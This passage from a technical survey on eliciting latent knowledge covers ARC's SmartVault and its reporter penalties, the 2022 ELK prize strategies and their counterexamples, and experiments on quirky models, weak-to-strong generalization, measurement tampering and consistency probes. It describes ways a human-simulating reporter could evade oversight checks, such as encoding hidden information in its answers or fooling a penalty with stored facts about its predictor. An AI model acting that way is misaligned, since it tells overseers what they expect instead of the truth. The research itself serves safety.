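Christiano and colleagues found this penalty's counterexample more hopeful than the earlier one, because a clever enough dataset might overcome it. They would count even a hybrid of translation and shortcuts as progress, since it must have learned how to translate. People with AI assistance could then try to learn the translation and the shortcuts separately, and answer questions with the translation alone. ARC estimated a chance of under 50 percent that the penalties could be improved enough to make typical bad reporters such hybrids.

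### Levin's and Schmidhuber's measures

Computer scientists had combined length and time in a single measure long before ARC. Leonid Levin's measure charges a program *p* for its length in bits, |p|, plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes, t(p):

> Kt-cost(p) = |p| + log₂ t(p)

The Kt complexity of a string is the lowest total, among all programs that print it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling a program's running time adds only one bit to its total.

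In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, which gives little weight to strings that no program can compute efficiently. As Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show, the weight it gives a string is, up to a constant factor,

> Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p)

where the sum runs over all programs that print the string. They propose a variant with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|), so that each program's weight is 2 raised to the power of minus its Kt-cost. Under their variant, all the strings that take more than *t* steps to compute have a combined weight of at most 1/t.

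ARC's time penalty uses the running time itself instead of its logarithm, and it ignores length unless the owners add a complexity penalty. This can change which reporter comes out ahead. In this invented example, the translator is shorter but slower:

| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps | Kt-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 5,000 | 2⁴⁰ | 5,040 |
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 2²⁰ | 10,020 |

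The translator has a much lower Kt-cost, and Schmidhuber's formula also gives it more weight. But ARC's time penalty favors the simulator, which is about a million times faster.

The formal priors are also designed for a different task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced the symbols so far. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time to compute and that theirs takes doubly exponential time. They also prove that neither is computable in polynomial time. ARC's penalty requires only measuring or estimating how long one network runs.

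### Late variables, many predictors and consistency

The predictor works out what happens in the room first and the video last, so a reporter that depends on the video looks suspicious. ARC considers penalizing the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation the predictor did to produce whatever the reporter reads. The translator could stop as soon as the predictor had worked out that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator would have to wait for the rest of the video, in case it showed a fake screen ripping.

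The two-bit vault can show how this fails. Suppose the predictor takes one step to work out S (whether there is an undetected screen) and ten more to work out D (whether the diamond is in the room). Add to the training data the state where the diamond sits behind a screen (D = 1, S = 1), which both reporters get right. The translator needs D every time, which takes 11 steps. A reporter that computes "D or S" can stop after one step whenever S is 1, because the answer is then 1 whatever D is. It averages about 7.7 steps over the three training states. In ARC's own example, which has the same structure, a robber rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe becomes clear before the truth does.

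Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. The translator is specific to one predictor. It might, for example, check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would yield nonsense in a predictor that arranged its variables differently. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. However, a simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of its predictor and answering nonsensically when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is large but simple to describe, like a model of many atoms that all obey the same laws. Later critics pointed out an even simpler way to avoid ARC's version of the penalty, in which the simulator stores only the predictor's size and answers nonsensically when attached to a smaller one.

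ARC also suggests looking for inconsistencies across many cases. Suppose an innocuous-looking action often helps a robber to tamper with the camera. When the vault takes this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49 percent chance and a successful defense of the diamond a 1 percent chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A viewer who does not know what the action does considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations for why the diamond looks safe. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25 percent of cases, but almost never both together. If its reports of the two were unrelated, as the events are in the predictor, it would report both in about 6 percent of cases. Training could penalize this pattern.

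A reporter could learn to adjust its answers to pass such checks. To do that, it would have to know which way people are mistaken, which might require running the huge predictor many times. ARC replies that a model only somewhat better than the human one might reveal enough of the mistakes with a small fraction of the computation. Christiano and his coauthors call their argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large speed advantage.

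### The 2022 prizes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new ones. The table covers five of the six families of prize-winning proposals. The sixth is Demski's proposal to change the predictor's state through the reporter, which can fail if there is a hidden record of the change.

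| Strategy | Why it might favor the translator | How a bad reporter could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers carry useful information about the predictor's state | It encodes information in its answers to questions that people cannot settle |
| Penalize abrupt changes in the answers | A viewer's belief can flip when the situation has barely changed | The predictor's state may not change smoothly with the situation, so the translator's answers jump too |
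| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads | The translator may need only a few variables | It reads whichever variables settle what a person will believe |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression could discard what a simulator needs | The compression itself simulates a person and keeps only her conclusions |
| Train reporters for a series of growing predictors | A small update to an honest reporter may be cheaper than a switch to simulation | It translates the old parts of the predictor and simulates a person for a new part |

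The second strategy is to penalize sudden jumps in a reporter's answers between similar situations. In an imagined series of thefts, the robber's screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator gives almost the same answers about the last two attempts, but the simulator switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. Penalizing that jump requires a measure of how similar two situations are. The obvious measure, how close the predictor's states are, can fail because if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its state but would greatly change what the state represented.

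The last strategy compares the complexity that each option would add at a given stage. Using the figures in the complexity table, a predictor that grows by 50 concepts at a time adds 2,500 units to the translator at each stage. A new simulator would add 10,000, so the reporter would keep translating even after the predictor had passed 1,000 concepts. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely different way of representing the world. If this added 1,000 concepts at once, extending the translator would add 50,000 units, and a simulator for the new part would be simpler.

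Several of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating, which may not be true of a real network. When ARC rejected some of the prize-winning ideas, it also assumed, pessimistically, that a bad reporter can find and use the necessary trick efficiently.

### Circuits and the cost of translation

A later proposal, the *circuit prior*, penalizes a reporter according to the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes its answers. Such a circuit has no loops, so a step that a program repeats a thousand times needs separate gates for each repetition. Circuit size therefore reflects both the program's length and its running time.

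It also ranks the hybrid differently. Suppose each millisecond in the earlier example corresponds to 1,000 gates. A circuit has a fixed size, so it must be large enough for its hardest question. If the training questions include any hard ones, the simulator needs 100,000 gates and the translator 20,000. The hybrid needs the translator plus a 5,000-gate simulator for easy questions, or 25,000 gates if the two share none. The translator is then the smallest, although the hybrid had the lowest average time. But if all the training questions are easy, a 5,000-gate simulator is enough, so the proposal still depends on the training set including hard questions. Its proposers accept that they need this assumption and regard it as fragile.

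They add a second charge, which revives the idea of penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. It asks how much of the predictor remains to be specified, given that the reporter works with it. For the translator, they argue, almost nothing remains. The simulator depends only on the predictor's model of people, so it has to pay for the rest. The translator is then preferred if

> size of translator < size of simulator + size of the predictor without its model of people

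If the translator had 50,000 gates and the simulator 10,000, the rest of the predictor would need more than 40,000 gates for the translator to be preferred. Memorizing parts of the predictor no longer helps the simulator, because each gate it checks adds one gate to its size and removes at most one from the rest of its penalty. A more efficient check could still defeat the penalty, and although the proposers think one would be hard to build, they cannot rule it out. They call the change a strict improvement but not a solution, since the simulator would still be preferred if the predictor were small enough.

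Demski raised a more basic worry, that the translator might be too hard for any training procedure to find. To make this precise, he defined degrees of knowledge with a formula like Levin's. An agent has knowledge of degree L if some program computes the right answer in every situation and its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most L. A program of length 6 that takes 8 steps gives knowledge of degree 9, because log₂ 8 is 3. By this standard, a person knows what 2 times 4 is at a very low degree. She also "knows" the factors of a 600-digit number, but at a degree so high that she could never state them.

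Demski argued that ELK is intractable if translation can require arbitrarily large resources, so a solution requires showing that it can't. Christiano replied that the translator may be arbitrarily large in absolute terms, but probably not relative to the predictor. If the predictor contains only information it uses to lower its loss, the translator might need no more resources than the predictor plus an amount that depends on the human model. A critic objected that the predictor could represent the diamond's location and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would then have to compute that itself, and other questions might require much longer computations. The critic thought the owners could still hope for a reporter that honestly answers a limited list of questions, which may be enough for a vault.

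The same critic also concluded from this line of work that a method for selecting the translator must take account of the particular predictor. Two predictors might predict the same video even though only one of them represents the theft, so a reporter that is right for one could be wrong for the other. This would be an objection to a plain complexity or time penalty, but not to the circuit proposal's second penalty. A commenter doubted the argument because a translator attached to the wrong predictor would probably produce nonsense, which training could detect, rather than the answers a person would give.

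### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some more recent proposals rely on something other than the reporter's complexity or running time, such as restricting which functions it can learn. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that when evaluations are weighted sums of features, the ambiguity disappears if the cases people understand vary enough in those features.

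In the two-bit vault, such a reporter would output *a*D + *b*S for some numbers *a* and *b*. The two original training states show that *a* is 1 but leave *b* open. A correct label of 1 for the diamond behind a screen then gives *a* + *b* = 1, so *b* must be 0 and the reporter outputs D. The label rules out "D or S" only because that function is not a weighted sum of D and S. Without the restriction, the label would fit both functions. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the network's features combine as weighted sums.

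The 2026 paper *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is each time. In deployment, the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC considered a similar idea among the prize entries, in which each label came with its overseer's number, and more careful overseers had higher numbers. ARC worried that the reporter would learn how the labels arose for each number in the training data, and might then answer badly when given a higher number, because nothing in training corresponded to it. The 2026 proposal seems to have the same problem, unless the model has learned what improves from one level to the next and can continue the pattern.

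*MechELK* (2026) leaves the trained weights unchanged. It searches for a direction in the network's internal state that represents the hidden knowledge, then adds a multiple of that direction to the state while the network is answering. It chooses the multiple by testing on a small set of questions for which the network's knowledge is already established. If people's beliefs were also correct on all those questions, the test could not show whether the adjustment had brought out the truth or a prediction of what people believe.

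### Fixing a meaning and selecting a network

A philosopher who holds that a speaker means the simplest function that fits her use of a word is interpreting a speaker who already exists. The speaker's answers and dispositions stay the same whichever function is simplest. ARC's penalty is applied while the reporter is being trained, so a different penalty could produce a network that gives different answers during a theft.

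Kripke objected that simplicity can guide us to a fact only if there is one. This objection doesn't apply to a simplicity penalty in training, because there is a fact about which weights training produces, and the penalty helps determine it. Similarly, a breeder who always keeps the puppies with the shortest legs will get short-legged dogs, whether or not short legs are evidence of anything.

If two programming languages rank addition and quus differently, a philosopher who uses description length to settle meaning has to justify choosing one of them. The owners of the vault don't have to justify their measure. They can penalize squared weights, milliseconds or gates, and an arbitrary measure is fine if it leads to the translator. But such a measure is hard to find. They could define one that gives the translator no penalty, but only if they could already recognize the translator.

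Procedures that compute the same function can differ in running time, but they share a description length, which is the length of the shortest program for that function. The copier and the checker, two of the circuits for the vault, both compute D in all four states, but the checker takes longer because it also computes what the viewer would believe. A time penalty would therefore favor the copier, which would still give the right answer if someone threw a cloth over the camera. ARC's complexity penalty could also separate the two, since it measures the network's own weights rather than the shortest program for the function.

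Speed would be an awkward way to settle what a speaker means. On small sums, quus takes slightly longer than addition, because someone computing it has to check both numbers before adding. On long sums it is much faster, because she can answer 5 as soon as she sees that a number has more than two digits. So addition is faster on the sums in Kripke's story, but quus is faster on average over all pairs of numbers up to some large limit. A philosopher would need a reason to count one set of sums and not the other. The owners measure speed on their training questions, so a reporter can be fast on those questions and still give wrong answers to others.

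If the human simulator is the simpler reporter, both uses of simplicity lead to the wrong answer by the owners' standard. A simplicity penalty makes training more likely to produce the simulator. And someone who knew only the training answers, and used the simplest function that fits them to interpret the reporter, would conclude that an output of 1 means "a viewer would believe the diamond is in the room". That reading would make the simulator's answer during a theft correct.

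Another proposal is to penalize the length of the shortest *explanation* of a network's behavior instead of the network's size, which can be very different. A short program can compute a hash (a scrambled code) from the first 2,000 primes, but explaining the result probably requires going through the whole calculation. Conversely, a large circuit may have a short explanation if a single input nearly always decides its output. Explanation length also differs from running time, since one sentence can explain a loop that repeats a million times.

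The hope that the translator's success has the shortest explanation rests on the assumption that any other successful reporter also reads the predictor's concept of a diamond, and then does something more than report it. The human simulator may never use that concept. In the two-bit vault, it reads the video and applies a model of the viewer, and it matches the training labels because a viewer produced them by watching the video. That explanation does not mention D, and it need not be longer than an explanation of how the translator finds the diamond in a large predictor.

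## Experiments on reporters trained where truth and human judgment agree

ARC predicts which reporter would need fewer computational resources, but researchers have to test a particular network to find out which function it learned. The basic design is to train a reporter on cases where the truth and a fallible judge agree, then test it on cases where they differ, keeping the true answers to the test cases out of training. In the two-bit vault, researchers would train with no screen (S = 0) and test on successful thefts (D = 0, S = 1).

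If a reporter outputs 0 in 90 of 100 thefts, "D or S" poorly describes its behavior in those cases. It might still simulate a better judge who detects most of these thefts, and the score doesn't determine what its answers mean.

Researchers need to know the truth about their test cases, so they can't use cases that nobody understands. They usually weaken the judge instead, replacing the human with a simple rule, a small model or a set of measurements. The judge's errors also have to follow a pattern, because no reporter can learn to predict random ones. Researchers would therefore learn little about a judge with consistent blind spots by testing one that errs at random.

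### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to give right answers in one context and wrong answers in another. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with both correct answers and answers produced by a mistaken rule. In the addition set, the rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true. Each model learned to give the correct answers when the prompt contained the name Alice and the rule's answers when it contained the name Bob. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

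The reporter in this experiment was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. The researchers fitted each probe to the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. To compare methods, they used

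> gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts set the floor, which averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, 0.87. The best method compared the network's state after each of the two possible answers. It scored 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling.

The rival function that fit the probe's training data was the answer the network was about to give, which is true in Alice's contexts and often false in Bob's. This function differs from human belief and from Bob's rule, which did not fit the training data because it often gives the wrong answer to Alice's questions. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the network's answer.

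The results varied between question sets. On science questions, the best method recovered only 40 percent of the gap. On capital cities and on authors, the floor and ceiling were nearly equal because the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the comparison provides little evidence. For Mistral 7B, the average over all methods fell from 63 to 41 percent when the questions came in many styles instead of one. The setup also made the truth easier to find than it might be in the SmartVault, because every quirky model had been trained to give correct answers for Alice, while a predictor trained only to forecast video would not have been trained to answer questions about the diamond.

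### Students that copy their supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the judge. They first trained it on correct answers, then used its answers to new questions as labels for a larger model from the GPT-4 family. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling. They used much the same formula to measure how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling was recovered. If the small model is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the larger model trained on the small model's labels reaches 75 percent, it has recovered half the gap.

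The supervisor's mistakes stayed in the training data. If those mistakes were learnable, Friedl and colleagues' companion theorem would predict evaluation simulators, but it applies only to robustly capable agents, and these students had limited data and training. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Across 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25 percent of the gap when the smallest supervisor taught it. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 percent.

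The third kind of task, after the language tasks and chess, was predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent on it. The correct label in this task is itself a human judgment, so even a perfect student would be predicting what people think.

The students repeated some of the supervisor's errors, since in many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. For example, if a supervisor is right in 70 of 100 cases and the student agrees with it in 80, they share at least ten mistakes. Some shared mistakes may come from questions that are hard for both models, so agreement alone doesn't prove imitation. Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging unless the larger students were just bad at predicting what a small model would get wrong.

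Burns and colleagues tested that possibility by making imitation trivial. Every question included an added sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. The table gives the average share of the gap that students recovered.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Supervisor's answer in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels only | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Labels and the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

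This result is worrying for the vault's owners, because if the predictor already models people, a reporter could read a viewer's belief from it just as easily. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior more prominently than their student models represented the behavior of small models.

In another test, every training label was correct. Models trained on chess puzzles that people find easy, typically 50,000 of them, and were then tested on hard ones. They did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had before this training, or slightly worse. No mistaken judge supplied the labels, so a reporter can fail on hard cases without having learned to predict anyone's belief.

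*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers another reason why students outperform their supervisors, which is that the two models may have different knowledge. For example, a student that starts at 60 percent accuracy could learn from a supervisor at 70 percent and reach 75. The study tests whether the similarity between student and supervisor predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. To the extent that complementary knowledge explains the gain, the student learned something new from its supervisor and did not only draw on knowledge it already had.

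### Tampering that measurements miss

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a test closer to the SmartVault. It uses four new datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part includes fake successes, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. The training procedures could use the measurements but not the truth about untrusted cases.

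One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Each program measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and prints a description of them. In one fake success, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and other commands make the measured shine and the printed description match those of a diamond.

| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Trusted share | Outcome |
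|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor on an AI's profits | 3,825 | 11% | Three techniques beat the baselines, but none came close to the ceiling |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 25% | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
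| Function correctness | Tests that a program passes | 113,560 | 10% | No technique closed much of the gap |

The score was the probability that a reporter ranks a real success above a fake one, and the ceiling was the score of a reporter trained on the true answers. (According to the paper's text, no technique came close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, but its summary table shows four that did.) On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted cases did worse than chance, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. They relied on some feature whose correlation with real success reversed outside the trusted cases.

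The technique that worked best on the stories also used untrusted cases. It trained a probe to recognize cases where some measurements were positive and others negative, since failed tampering often leaves such a mixture. The probe might then also recognize tampering that succeeds completely. The technique requires several measurements and some failed attempts at tampering, so it would not work in the two-bit vault, which has one camera and a screen that always fools the viewer.

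In three of the datasets, the rival function tracked readings or test results rather than anyone's belief. The stories come closer to belief, because GPT-4 predicted what an auditor would find. But GPT-4 also supplied the "truth" about whether the AI in the story had made its profit, so the test compared two of GPT-4's answers. The measurement errors were easier to learn in some datasets than in others. Networks trained on the simulator's task, predicting whether all the measurements would be positive, reached an AUROC of 0.93 for the diamond and 0.91 for the stories, but only 0.75 for text properties and 0.80 for function correctness, where even this task was hard.

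### Probes that look for consistency

Another approach dispenses with labels and looks for something in the network that behaves as truth should. *Contrast-consistent search*, which comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), starts with pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns a probability *p* to the first and *q* to the second, and training minimizes

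> (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, and it keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method's inventors expected few features other than truth to meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve zero loss. Let *h* be 1 or 0 depending on the feature, and set p = h and q = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. In the vault, D and "D or S" both have zero loss. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but not that a linear probe could express it or that training would find it.

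The researchers therefore ran experiments with 50 random seeds for each method. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes, including two kinds that ignore consistency, fell to chance accuracy on the reviews, and many sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

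In another experiment, the prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether two words in the prompt matched. Since Alice's opinions were random, her mistakes also had no pattern for a probe to learn.

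In a further version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts by topic and always got companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer for a new text about a company before she had given an opinion on it, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to predicting a mistaken belief, though Alice is a fictional character with one stated prejudice.

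### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated such tests with a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. One method, which resembles the owners' plan, trains a probe on easy statements with known answers about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to harder questions. The researchers used plain prompting and random probes as baselines, and methods with access to the true labels as ceilings.

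Each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked whether a set of political claims were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth. Only ensembles, which combined many probes, avoided this.

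The easy-to-hard probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Methods that learned from the commands themselves never exceeded 0.75 when at least 99 percent of their training examples were safe. All the methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, as about mathematics. A reporter with this fault would not warn the owners when a question was beyond it.

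The rivals in these tests were again stand-ins, though political leaning is at least a systematic feature, unlike the character's agreement, which was random. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole network.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which five human annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which was the man's. They were right about 60 percent of 100 test pairs. The paper classes this task among those where pretrained models far outperform people. A reporter trained only on pairs that people judged correctly, then tested on pairs that fooled them, would face something like the owners' problem, with actual human belief as the rival. But 60 percent is so close to guessing that the annotators' mistakes may have had little pattern. The paper's own method, which uses no labels, did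 no better than random guessing when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involved the sun.

Other researchers give a model a secret and try to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a particular word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model, rather than a separate program that decodes its internal state, to reveal what the model knows. A secret word makes success easy to check, but the secret-word experiment had no mistaken judge for the model to imitate. It tested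 whether researchers can find knowledge that a model conceals, and the human simulator does not conceal any knowledge.

All these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026, so they do not establish which function a current system would learn.

### Whether networks favor short functions

A direct way to measure a network's bias is to draw its weights at random many times, keep the networks that fit the training data, and count which functions they compute. The two-bit vault is small enough to do this exactly. Let the reporter be a single artificial neuron that outputs 1 when

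> aD + bS + c > 0

and draw *a*, *b* and *c* independently and evenly from the numbers between −1 and 1. Of the neurons that fit the two training states, exactly one third compute D, one third compute "D or S", and one third compute "D and not S". (A single neuron cannot compute "exactly one of D and S".) D has the shortest formula, but random choice does not favor it.

If the neuron's inputs are D and V (whether the video shows a diamond) instead of D and S, and the training data cover the same states of the vault, three sevenths of the neurons that fit the data give the true answer during a theft and four sevenths give the viewer's answer. The choice of inputs therefore affects which reporter is more common. Gradient descent need not reach all the fitting weights equally often, so the proportions it produces could differ from both counts.

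Burns and colleagues trained student networks on several sets of labels that had the same number of errors but in different patterns. In one set, the labels were wrong for the longest questions, a pattern that one short rule describes. In another, the errors were random, so describing them requires a list. The students learned the errors about long questions much faster than they learned those of an ordinary weak supervisor. With random errors, they often kept getting closer to the truth throughout training. A preference for short descriptions would produce these results.

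However, a rule that is short in English may be hard for a network to learn. In the quirky models' question about authors, Bob accepted any author with the correct first name, and the networks barely learned his errors. The owners could use a measured preference for short functions to predict which reporter they would get only if they also knew how long each one was in the terms their predictor uses.
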